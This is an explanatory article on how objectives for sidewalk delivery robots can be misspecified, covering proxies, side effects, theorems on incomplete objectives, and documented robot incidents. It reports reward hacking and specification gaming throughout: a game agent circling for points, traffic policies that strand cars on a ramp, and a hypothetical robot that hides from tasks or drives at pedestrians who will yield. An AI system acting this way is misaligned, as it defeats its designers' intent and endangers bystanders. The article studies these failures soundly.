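# Specifying objectives for robots: how a sidewalk robot told to be fast can endanger pedestrians and cyclists

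## What does it mean to give a robot an objective?

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large or as small as possible. Designers have to express what they want from a robot as a quantity a computer can calculate. The robot's behaviour then depends on that quantity, which may not capture what they meant. AI safety researchers study this problem under the name "specification".

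Sidewalk robots are a simple example. These small wheeled robots carry deliveries along sidewalks and crossings, sometimes with remote human help, and most of the people they pass have nothing to do with the delivery. If designers rewarded such a robot only for speed, its objective would not include those people at all. This speed-only robot is hypothetical. No company is known to have run one, and the commercial robots described below have a low top speed and stop for obstacles.

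### The machine and how it moves

Starship says its robots have driven more than 6 million miles in 20 countries. It lists them as weighing about 80 pounds (36 kg) without cargo and travelling at about 4 mph (6.4 km/h). The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, a catalogue entry for a single machine, lists a lower weight of 25 kg with the flagpole and a length of about 70 cm. Avride's *delivery robot* is longer, at 91.5 cm, and carries up to 25 kg of cargo at up to 8 km/h (5 mph), or just over two metres per second.

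Before Starship begins work in an area, it maps the sidewalk routes and the only points where robots may cross a road. Along the route, software on the robot has to choose the next movement many times a second. *Motion and Path Planning for a Differential Drive Robot* (Loomets, 2023), a master's thesis written with Starship, describes one way to do this. The planner starts from the robot's current position and velocity and tests commands, each made up of a forward speed and a turning rate. It predicts where each command would put the robot a fraction of a second later and branches again from there, building a tree of perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 predicted states that reaches one to five seconds ahead. It adds up penalties along the branches, selects the path with the lowest total, and starts over 10 to 50 times a second. Loomets compared this proposed planner in simulation with the one Starship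 then used, and ran it on a real robot only in the background, to measure the load on the processor.

Companies differ in how closely people watch their robots. Starship says a remote assistant monitors its robots constantly. Avride says its robots need no continuous oversight, and remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck, breaks down or meets an extraordinary situation. According to *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), an article by Avride's head of autonomous delivery, the robot also sends a camera snapshot every few seconds to a remote vision-language model, a large AI model that interprets images. If the model detects something like a crime scene or unmapped roadwork, it alerts a human assistant. The model does not steer the robot, because the delay and the dependence on a network connection would make that unsafe. In ordinary driving, then, the onboard software controls an Avride robot's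 movements.

### Reward, policy and proxy

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action in each situation. A reward function is an objective in the form of a score for each step, which the robot adds up over time. If a trip has n steps, and the robot takes action a₁ in situation s₁, a₂ in situation s₂ and so on, its total reward is

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

where r is the reward function. Since nobody can predict exactly what pedestrians and traffic will do, the usual aim is a policy with the highest R on average over the ways a trip could go. Suppose that each second on the road scores minus one. R is then minus the length of the trip in seconds, and the best policy is the one with the shortest average trip. Two trips of equal length score the same, whatever happened to the people along the way, because nothing enters R except through r.

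Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide for policymakers, note that "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" are roughly equivalent terms. Engineers generally maximise a reward and minimise the others. Rudner and Toner's main point is that designers usually have to settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity they optimise in place of what they want.

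Loomets explains why a planner might use current speed as a stand-in for arrival time. The obvious measure of a quick trip is when the robot reaches its goal, but a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead cannot use it, since every path it considers ends before the goal. Current speed is available at every moment and usually goes with an early arrival. On a sharp turn, however, high speed may work against arriving early.

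### Where the objective sits in a real robot

In a hand-written planner, the objective is the cost that the software calculates repeatedly on the street as it compares paths. Loomets expressed every cost in US dollars so the planner could weigh wheel wear against lost time or the risk of driving off the sidewalk.

| What the designer wants | What the planner adds up |
|---|---|
| Little wear on the robot | Metres driven × cost of a repair ÷ metres between repairs |
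| A quick trip | Metres driven × seconds per metre × cost of a second of the robot's time |
| Movements that pedestrians can predict | Distance from a line along the robot's proper side of the sidewalk, summed over time, × a chosen rate |
| No driving off the sidewalk | Estimated probability of leaving it, summed over time, × a chosen cost |

Small choices in such a list have large effects. Seconds per metre is one divided by speed, so a robot turning on the spot would incur an infinite cost, and Loomets had to cap the term because that manoeuvre is sometimes useful. Without the third cost in the table, the lowest-cost path after a corner stayed on the outer side of the sidewalk instead of returning to the robot's own side. The cost function accounts for pedestrians only through the rule about keeping to one side, and none of its four terms penalizes a collision with a person. Starship's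 robots still respond to people, though. The company says that they slow down for an object beside them and stop for one in front.

A robot can also be given an objective through training. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot built to lead a blind person along sidewalks and corridors. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, here in a simulator, and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. The reward function has 14 terms. Eight are penalties for collisions, one for each pairing of the robot or its handler with a wall, an obstacle, a pedestrian or ground off the path. The other six encourage a moderate forward speed, discourage sideways movement, turning and jerks, and favour keeping two safety zones clear. Training takes about ten minutes. On the street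 the robot runs the policy and no longer uses the reward function, so the objective affects its movements only as far as training succeeded.

Many robots combine learned and hand-written parts. Milo's commands pass through a separate safety filter, which slows the robot as it nears an obstacle and stops it at a critical distance. The filter is there partly because the reward function gives priority to the handler's safety, so the policy may take the robot close to an obstacle to leave the handler more room. In three test runs around a rubbish bin and a planter, the handler stayed clear every time and the robot touched the planter twice. Three runs are few, but the pattern fits the priorities the designers wrote down.

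Some designers write no reward function. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a food-delivery robot partly on 300 hours of recordings from 281 robots under remote human control, and then on corrections by people who took over when the robot was about to do something unsafe or rude. The robot still has an objective, because training reduces the difference between the policy's planned path and the human's, and makes the corrected action more probable than the rejected one. This objective uses resemblance to a human driver as a proxy for good driving.

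### Three levels of specification

In 2018, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three descriptions of a system's objective, which Rudner and Toner illustrate with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designers want, which is for the robot to put the mug in its place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what they build in, perhaps a score for keeping a distance from other objects, with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the objective that people can infer from the robot's behaviour in use.

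The ideal specification for a delivery robot might start with a warm meal, a prompt arrival and no injuries. It would also cover wheelchair users who need the whole width of the sidewalk, ambulance crews, dogs on long leads, and much else that nobody would think of until it happened. The design specification of the speed-only robot just subtracts one point for each second. Somebody who watched that robot hold its top speed past a crowded bus stop would infer that its objective included arrival time but not the crowd's safety. This revealed specification matches the design specification, but both differ from the ideal. The objective is misspecified, meaning that the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour the robot's designers want.

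The revealed specification can also differ from the design. Loomets's planner penalised straying from the proper side of the sidewalk, yet on a simulated turn of more than 90 degrees the robot swung out to the middle, where it might hinder people trying to pass. Other penalties may have outweighed this one, or the search may have missed a path with a lower total penalty, but the behaviour alone doesn't show which.

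Readers can't treat an advertisement as a design specification. Avride's website, written in the robot's voice, includes the line "My only aim is to complete the task swiftly" in a passage about privacy. But on the same page, the company promises that the robot keeps its distance from people and stops if something appears in its path.

*Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, although outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. If its designers specify only that it be as quick as possible, the optimal course of action may include some of these side effects, which are changes to the world that the task does not require and the objective does not count. Poole and Mackworth add that the robot can go wrong in too many ways to specify them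 all for each task. The example of the ants also shows that someone has to decide which harms belong in the ideal specification.

### Four kinds of failure

A robot may run into someone whether its objective is good or bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, and divides wrong objectives into two types: negative side effects and reward hacking.

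Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves out something that matters. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but that penalty doesn't cover the room's electrical sockets or walls. A sidewalk robot rewarded only for speed might deliver its parcel early by cutting across a cyclist's path, because waiting would take two seconds and its objective doesn't account for the cyclist.

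In reward hacking, a system finds an easy way to maximise its objective as written while defeating the objective's purpose. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot could throw all the mail in the garbage, so that none remains undelivered, or hide so that nobody can give it new tasks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes software that controlled a boat in a racing video game. It earned extra reward for hitting green blocks on the course, and learned to keep circling through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A sidewalk robot rewarded for speed but not for arriving could similarly circle an empty plaza without making its delivery. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and warn that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. Reward hacking overlaps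 with omission, since a loophole exists only where the designer left something out, but in reward hacking the intended task is not completed.

Training can also fail to instil a good objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall into three errors, which add up:

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises when the best policy is too complicated for the model to represent. Estimation error arises when the training data differ from the world, as when a simulator has no children on scooters. Optimisation error remains when training stops before it has found the best policy available. Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none of the three is ever zero, so no trained system exactly satisfies its objective. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the shortfall matters, and it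 may matter little if a robot passes people at 98 cm instead of the metre its objective called for.

On real sidewalks the shortfall can be much larger. Without a special correction, a network built by He and colleagues relied heavily on the GPS position of the goal, which encourages a policy to take the shortest line and neglect obstacles and sidewalk edges. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), a robot trained by imitation drove routes of 20 to 400 metres, and a pedestrian crossed its path twice on each. Its success rate at avoiding the pedestrian was 0.76, and a human operator had to take over four times on the 400-metre route. CityWalker, an earlier policy, had a success rate of 0.18 and needed 19 takeovers. The people whose driving the robots copied presumably did better than either.

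Finally, a robot with a good objective and sound training can still fail because of faulty perception. Nefedov gives the example of fresh, wet cement that looks like grey sidewalk. Even a robot with a severe penalty for leaving the sidewalk would drive into it, because it would mistake the cement for sidewalk. Golemo and colleagues met a similar error in Milo's software for finding walkable ground, which marked a wall as walkable when the robot faced it. They responded by starting the robot facing elsewhere. In a street test, it can be hard to tell a perception failure from poor training. When an imitation-trained robot fails to avoid a pedestrian, it may have learned badly when to give way, or it may not have detected the pedestrian. A better-written objective would not fix either problem.

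## Why would a robot told to be fast endanger people?

A robot whose only objective is speed would treat a collision only as lost time. It would have no reason to aim for people, and would often avoid them because collisions would slow it down. But even if it calculated the delays correctly, it would accept a lot of risk to other people to shorten its trip.

### A trip with invented numbers

Suppose a 50 kg robot has 400 metres to travel and passes 20 people on the way. It loses one point per second. It can drive at 4 m/s, nearly twice the top speed of Avride's robot, or at 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walking pace. Its chance of hitting each person is 1 in 10,000 at the higher speed and 1 in 1,000,000 at the lower. If it hits someone, it is delayed 30 seconds and then drives on. The numbers for this robot are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

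The average score for a trip is

score = −(T + n × p × d)

where T is the driving time, n the number of people, p the chance of hitting each one and d the delay after a collision.

| Invented example | At 4 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 100 s | 267 s |
| Collisions per trip, on average | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Time lost to collisions, on average | 0.06 s | 0.0006 s |
| Average score | about −100 | about −267 |

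Driving fast saves 167 seconds and loses 0.06 seconds, so the best policy under this objective is to drive fast. Better estimates of the risk would hardly matter, because the robot could hit five of the 20 people on every trip, lose 150 seconds to the delays, and still arrive 17 seconds ahead of the slower robot.

The fast robot hits someone about once in 500 trips, and the slow one about once in 50,000. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would therefore hit about two people a day at the higher speed and about one person every 50 days at the lower speed. The robot's mass greatly affects how badly it hurts anyone it hits, but the score does not include mass.

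Only the 30-second delay protects people in this example, and nobody put it there for that purpose. If a collision ended the trip, the robot would stop losing points, so hitting someone early would improve its score. If hard impacts broke its wheels and delayed it for hours, it would take great care around lamp posts but less around people, because hitting a softer body is less likely to break a wheel. A designer can add a penalty for collisions, but it has to be large enough to outweigh 167 seconds at odds like these.

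The robot in the example makes no mistakes. It knows the risks exactly and chooses the policy that scores best.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The slow trip would have scored better with other numbers, so the example shows only that a speed objective can endanger people. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which an incomplete objective is bound to cause harm.

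In the model, a person values several features of the world, called attributes, and more of any attribute is better. The robot's proxy rises with some of these attributes and leaves out the rest. The world can contain only so much at once, and every attribute uses up part of that limit. In symbols, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with each attribute. The robot keeps improving its proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or forever if there is none.

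The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little, freeing some of the shared limit, and use that to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

On a sidewalk, promptness and room for pedestrians are limited mostly by the same space and time. A robot that leaves a wide margin around a pedestrian can't also take the straightest line. Suppose p is promptness, q is room for pedestrians, the limit is p² + q² ≤ 100, and people value p + q. The numbers are again invented, but the limit has the same form as one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

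| Promptness (p) | Room for pedestrians (q) | Value to people (p + q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that maximises promptness moves down the rows of the table. The step from the first row to the second helps people, who gain 3.2 of promptness and lose 1.6 of room. The step to the last row leaves them worse off, because they lose 2.8 of room for only 0.4 more promptness. A designer who tested the robot only as far as the second row would conclude that promptness was a good proxy.

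Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommendation system. The person in charge valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy included only two of the four. Whichever two it included, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

According to their second theorem, the robot will end up below any given level of value, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation, provided that the states which are both possible and acceptable form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or something bad. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this, since the first minute saved on a delivery is usually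 worth more than the tenth.

A robot told to be fast could still be safe without contradicting the theorems. The worst possible level of an omitted attribute may be tolerable. For example, a very light, padded robot at walking pace could annoy people but would be unlikely to injure them. The proxy may also not yet conflict with what it omits, as when a better map shortens the trip without making anyone worse off. Finally, the theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. A robot with a weak motor, or a planner that tests only a few thousand movements, may never get past the second row of the table.

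People can also intervene by regularly updating the proxy to include whatever they care about most at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will then keep making things better under two conditions. The world must change slowly compared with the designers' reactions, and the robot must give up an omitted attribute only when everything this frees goes toward raising the proxy. Without the second condition, the robot might destroy something of enormous value for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. A robot that could hold every omitted attribute constant would do no harm by raising its proxy, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such a robot to be hard to build.

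A sidewalk robot partly fits the model because it competes with people for space and the worst outcome for a pedestrian is very bad. But no real robot optimises completely, and companies revise their software. The theorems are therefore a better guide to whether a robot told only to be fast would tend to endanger people than to how much danger it would cause.

### People who step aside

The calculations so far assumed each pedestrian had a fixed chance of being hit. But pedestrians react to the robot, usually by getting out of its way, and the robot can save time by relying on that.

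Suppose one of the 20 people is standing with friends across the width of the sidewalk. Going round the group takes 6 seconds. Driving straight at them takes 2 seconds if they step aside, and 12 if they don't, because the robot has to stop and back out. If the chance that they step aside is y, driving straight takes 2y + 12(1 − y) seconds on average, which is less than 6 whenever y is above 0.6. Most people would probably move for a 50 kg machine, so the robot drives at them, and the more considerate people are, the more time it saves on average.

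A robot told to be fast can endanger people who don't move out of its way in time. They may not hear it, or they may be blind or unable to walk quickly. A cyclist may have to swerve into traffic to avoid it. In the robot's calculation, these people only slightly lower the score it maximizes.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built this kind of anticipation into a planner for cars. Earlier planners usually predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way, which made the cars defensive. The new planner also predicts how a human driver would respond to each path the car might take. If u is a path for the car and h(u) is the driver's predicted response, the car chooses

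the u that maximises R(u, h(u))

where R is the car's own reward. To predict responses, the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and worked out a reward function that would explain how they drove, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning.

With this planner, the car merged in front of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would brake. Cutting in was a result of the optimisation, not of a rule someone had written. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle instead waits and merges behind.

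*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation, describes a simulator test with ten licensed drivers. When the car's reward included a term for slowing the human down, the car cut in front of the drivers, and their speeds fell significantly. The result shows that such a car can influence real people when it is designed to. The speed-only robot has no such term, but it wouldn't need one to influence people. One behaviour the planner produced in the 2016 paper was merging in front of someone to reach the car's own goal faster.

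There is a reasonable case for cars like this. People also nudge into a lane and expect others to make room, and a car that never did so might wait a long time at a busy merge. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes the car's behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, and adds that the car avoids the merge if it detects that the other driver is distracted.

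That safety depends on predicting other people correctly. Sadigh's dissertation acknowledges that some drivers would not brake for a merging car, and the participants did not behave exactly as the model predicted. It also describes cars that nudge towards a driver to find out whether the driver is paying attention. In these experiments, a reward function that balanced safety against reaching a goal sometimes led to "getting dangerously close to the human vehicle and even collisions". A robot told only to be fast would not be rewarded for safety at all.

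*Courteous Autonomous Cars* helps separate the planner's effect from the objective's. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed that as optimisation improved, autonomous cars went from too conservative to too aggressive. They kept a planner that anticipates human responses and added a courtesy term to the car's objective. This term is the extra cost the car's behaviour imposes on the other driver, multiplied by a weight. In a simulated lane change, the car without this term merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep a steady speed. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) starts with a similar criticism of planners that maximise only the car's own reward, since human drivers often slow down to let someone in.

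A courtesy term measures how much worse off the robot makes someone, so it needs a situation to compare against. Sun and colleagues tested two such comparisons in a case where a human driver wanted to turn right and a robot car was coming from the left. The robot car slowed down and let the human go first when they compared the human's situation with a road without the robot car. It went first, and still counted as courteous, when they compared it with the robot car keeping its speed. To choose between these comparisons, the designers had to decide who was entitled to the road.

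Robots that only avoid people can freeze in a dense crowd, because their planners judge every path unsafe. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot that could beep to make pedestrians within a metre move away. The robot earned up to one point for reaching its destination, and less if it was late. It lost a quarter of a point for a collision and smaller amounts for beeping at people close by or passing within 20 cm of them. Nishimura and Yonetani call this a social dilemma. The robot and the crowd both do well if each gives way to the other, but the robot can do better by making the crowd always give way. If neither gives way, the flow of people breaks down.

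They compared this robot with SARL, an existing method that could only go round people, in 500 test runs for each size of crowd.

| People in the crowd | Collisions, with beep | Collisions, without | Ran out of time, with beep | Ran out of time, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

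The beep almost eliminated runs that took too long. With the beep, there were nearly twice as many collisions in the two middle-sized crowds but half as many in the largest. Across all crowd sizes, the collision rates were about equal, at 7.9% and 8.1%.

Nishimura and Yonetani then varied the penalty for beeping. With a lower penalty, the robot reached its destination more often among 15 people but less often among 20, because people had no space to move aside. They show one run in the larger crowd in which a robot beeped repeatedly and ended up in a collision. Relying on others to yield therefore worked until the place was very crowded, which is also where a mistake is most likely to affect someone.

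The simulated pedestrians followed a fixed rule and always moved away from the beep, whereas real ones might ignore it, refuse to move or complain to the city. Nishimura and Yonetani also included some penalty for beeping in every test, so their results are only limited evidence of how a robot would behave without one.

### Average speed and the blocked on-ramp

A speed objective can also leave people worse off when speed is close to what they want. Drivers on a highway want to get home soon, and a high average speed seems like nearly the same goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used a traffic simulator to test substituting average speed for that goal.

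In one simulation, cars from an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car ahead. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the acceleration of the remaining cars, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly in front and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes without too much acceleration. As a proxy, they rewarded the policy for a high average speed across the cars.

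Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars. But the people on the ramp were stuck there, so the average commute became much longer. The policy merged below a certain network size, and above that size the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, and warn that tests on smaller networks would give little sign of it.

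The harm in this experiment is delay, and nobody crashes. But the policy treats the cars on the ramp much as a robot rewarded only for speed would treat pedestrians, as obstacles to the quantity it maximises, and it keeps the cars waiting. A fleet of sidewalk robots rewarded for its average speed could similarly leave one robot at a busy crossing forever if its crossing would hold up the others.

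The merge was one of nine tests. Pan and colleagues built proxies for four simulated tasks and sorted the proxies into three types. Some give the right things the wrong weights, some use a different measure for the same idea, and some measure the right thing in too small an area.

| Simulated task | What the proxy did | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
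| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Used average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Gave too little weight to health | No | No |
| Pandemic policy | Ignored political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | Added a penalty for shooting | No | No |
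| Insulin dosing | Used health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. What counts as harm depends on which reward the researchers chose as the true one. In the insulin task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but another patient might prefer it. The blocked ramp is a clearer failure, since hardly anyone would defend leaving commuters stuck there.

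They also checked how closely each proxy tracked the true reward. In most cases the two were positively correlated, yet policies still exploited the difference between them. The exception was average speed, which was negatively correlated with the true reward, so the most vivid of the nine tests also has the worst proxy. The positive correlations are more worrying for a designer, because a proxy that tracks the true goal in ordinary driving may stop tracking it once a robot optimises it hard.

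The bad policies were also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of a small network that people had already judged acceptable, and flagged large differences. For the average-speed proxy, the three methods they tried rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three did better on some other tasks, but each fell below 60% on at least one.

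### Do more capable systems widen the gap?

Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other measures. When the policy in the traffic task could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In the video game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, even though larger networks had done no harm with either of the game's proxies.

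Greater capability also helped in some cases. When the game's proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary way. However, some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without playing.

Later theoretical work explains why a harder push on a proxy can do damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about systems trained on people's preferences, splits a learned reward into two parts:

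r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an output is, s is an irrelevant feature that also raises the reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the reward matches what people want. Suppose α is 0.6. A robot can pass a pedestrian politely, with q = 0.9 and s = 0, or briskly, with q = 0.5 and s = 1. The polite pass scores 0.54 and the brisk one 0.70. A robot that chose at random would pass politely half the time, but one that optimised perfectly would always pass briskly. These figures are invented, but the paper gives a similar two-option example, in which training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked like a good predictor beforehand.

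A small error in the reward can keep a system from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a constructed case. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, after which the system spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. The proxy reward is correct except in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives M/20. If M is 1,000 and each visit to the goal takes 1,000 time steps, going for the goal earns about 1 point per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal. Speed plays the same role for a delivery robot, because it is useful only if the robot arrives.

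The theorem applies to an example designed to show the effect, and Pan and colleagues found four proxies that did no harm as networks grew. So capability doesn't always widen the gap, but it often does, and small-scale tests may not reveal when it will. Greater capability would probably make a speed-only robot safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Better perception and steering would prevent some of the collisions that slow it down. But the same skills would let it pass closer to people, and better predictions would let it identify who is going to jump out of the way.

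*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises when its objective may be wrong. A designer can do this by, for example, keeping a robot close to behaviour that people already know is acceptable. In Pan and colleagues' merge task, using a small network in effect limited the optimisation, which kept the traffic moving.

### Would a competent engineer write such an objective?

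A reader could fairly object that nobody would build the speed-only robot. Loomets's planner and Milo's reward function both took much more than speed into account, and an engineer who proposed rewarding a delivery robot for speed alone would probably be turned down.

But the arguments above also apply when the objective includes more than speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover any proxy that omits at least one thing people value, however many others it includes. The reward function that produced near misses in Sadigh's experiments already included safety. In the traffic simulator, one of the harmful proxies included lane changes but penalised them too little, so a harm can still occur even when the objective penalises it.

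Competent designers leave things out of a robot's objective for ordinary reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare AI designers to people writing contracts. Economists have long recognised that contracts don't cover every case, because the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and working out every possibility costs too much. Designers also make mistakes and run short of time, and some of what people value is hard to measure.

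Suppose the engineer adds a penalty for hitting pedestrians. The robot keeps clear of them, but a cyclist brakes hard to avoid it and falls without touching it. The engineer adds a penalty for making cyclists brake. Then a woman with a pram sees the robot coming, steps off the kerb to let it through, and a car hits her. The robot has touched nobody and made no cyclist brake, so it loses no points. Each new penalty deals with a harm that someone has thought of or that has already happened.

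A delivery robot's objective can be dangerous if it leaves out something the robot can use up to save time, such as room on the sidewalk, other people's right of way, or their willingness to move. It can safely leave out the colour of the robot's flag, because no colour makes the robot faster.

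## Have real sidewalk robots hurt people because of their objectives?

Sidewalk robots have hurt people, but no public evidence shows that a badly chosen objective caused any of the injuries. The four best-documented cases are collisions between 2023 and 2026 with a parking attendant, two cyclists and a bus. The developer blames the robot's perception for the bus collision. In the other three cases, the companies have not said publicly why the robot moved as it did.

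Outsiders rarely see a robot's objective and have to rely on videos, witnesses and company statements. The same movement can result from reward hacking, poor training, faulty perception or an objective that leaves something out.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. The driver of an approaching bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (2026) describes footage from the bus's camera of the bus hitting the robot and pushing it across the road. The delivery company Bolt owns the robot, which Starship developed.

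Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot had misread the traffic light because it was dark out and an illuminated advertisement behind the light interfered with the reading. He also said that a light sensor had not worked properly and that the company would fix it, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤* (2026), a Chinese report based on El Cronista's. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an unofficial register of robot incidents, reports that Starship also blamed the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

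If this account is right, the main failure was perception. But a robot's objective also affects what it does with an uncertain reading. Suppose the robot estimates a probability p that the light is green. Waiting for the next green costs w, and crossing on red costs H on average. Crossing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × H < w

or, put another way, when p is greater than 1 − w/H. To take invented numbers, if waiting costs 60 points and crossing on red costs 600, the robot crosses once it is more than 90% sure of a green light. If crossing on red costs 60,000, it has to be more than 99.9% sure. With a poor view of the light, the first robot might go and the second would wait. A higher cost would not have helped in Tallinn, however, if the faulty reading came out as a near-certain green. Starship has not said how sure its software was.

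The transport company said that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. In its published explanation, Starship discussed only the light. It did not say whether the robot had detected the bus, or would have stopped for one while it was treating the light as green.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The Estonian public broadcaster ERR reported that the robot left before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). The transport company said this might be an offence. Starship denied that the robot had fled. According to The Machine Record, Starship said its data showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Andrei Novikov, a member of the transport company's board, said the police would have to establish the facts. In late November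 the register still listed only press reports for the case, and no regulator or court documents.

### A robot that reversed in Tempe

The Tempe case has the most detailed public record, because police at Arizona State University obtained video from two cameras. On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, waited for a Starship robot to pass on the sidewalk and then walked behind it. The robot suddenly reversed and knocked her down. The police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), lists a cut about four inches (10 cm) long on her arm and pain in her lower back.

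The video shows that the robot had earlier started to cross the exit of a parking garage, then stopped and backed up as a vehicle tried to enter. When it reversed into Perez a little later, the officer could see no vehicle entering and nothing else in front of the robot. It then drove forward several feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground.

Press accounts of this last movement differ from the police report. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024) reported that the robot hit her again. Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (2026) describes an allegation that the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The police analyst who reviewed the footage wrote that the robot stopped without hitting her a second time.

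The police recorded no crime. Perez sued Starship in July 2026 in Maricopa County Superior Court, alleging negligence and a defective product. She says she suffered a spinal fracture, and her lawyers describe the impairment as lifelong, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she is also suing an unidentified remote operator, alleging that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. The coverage from late July includes no response from Starship to these allegations.

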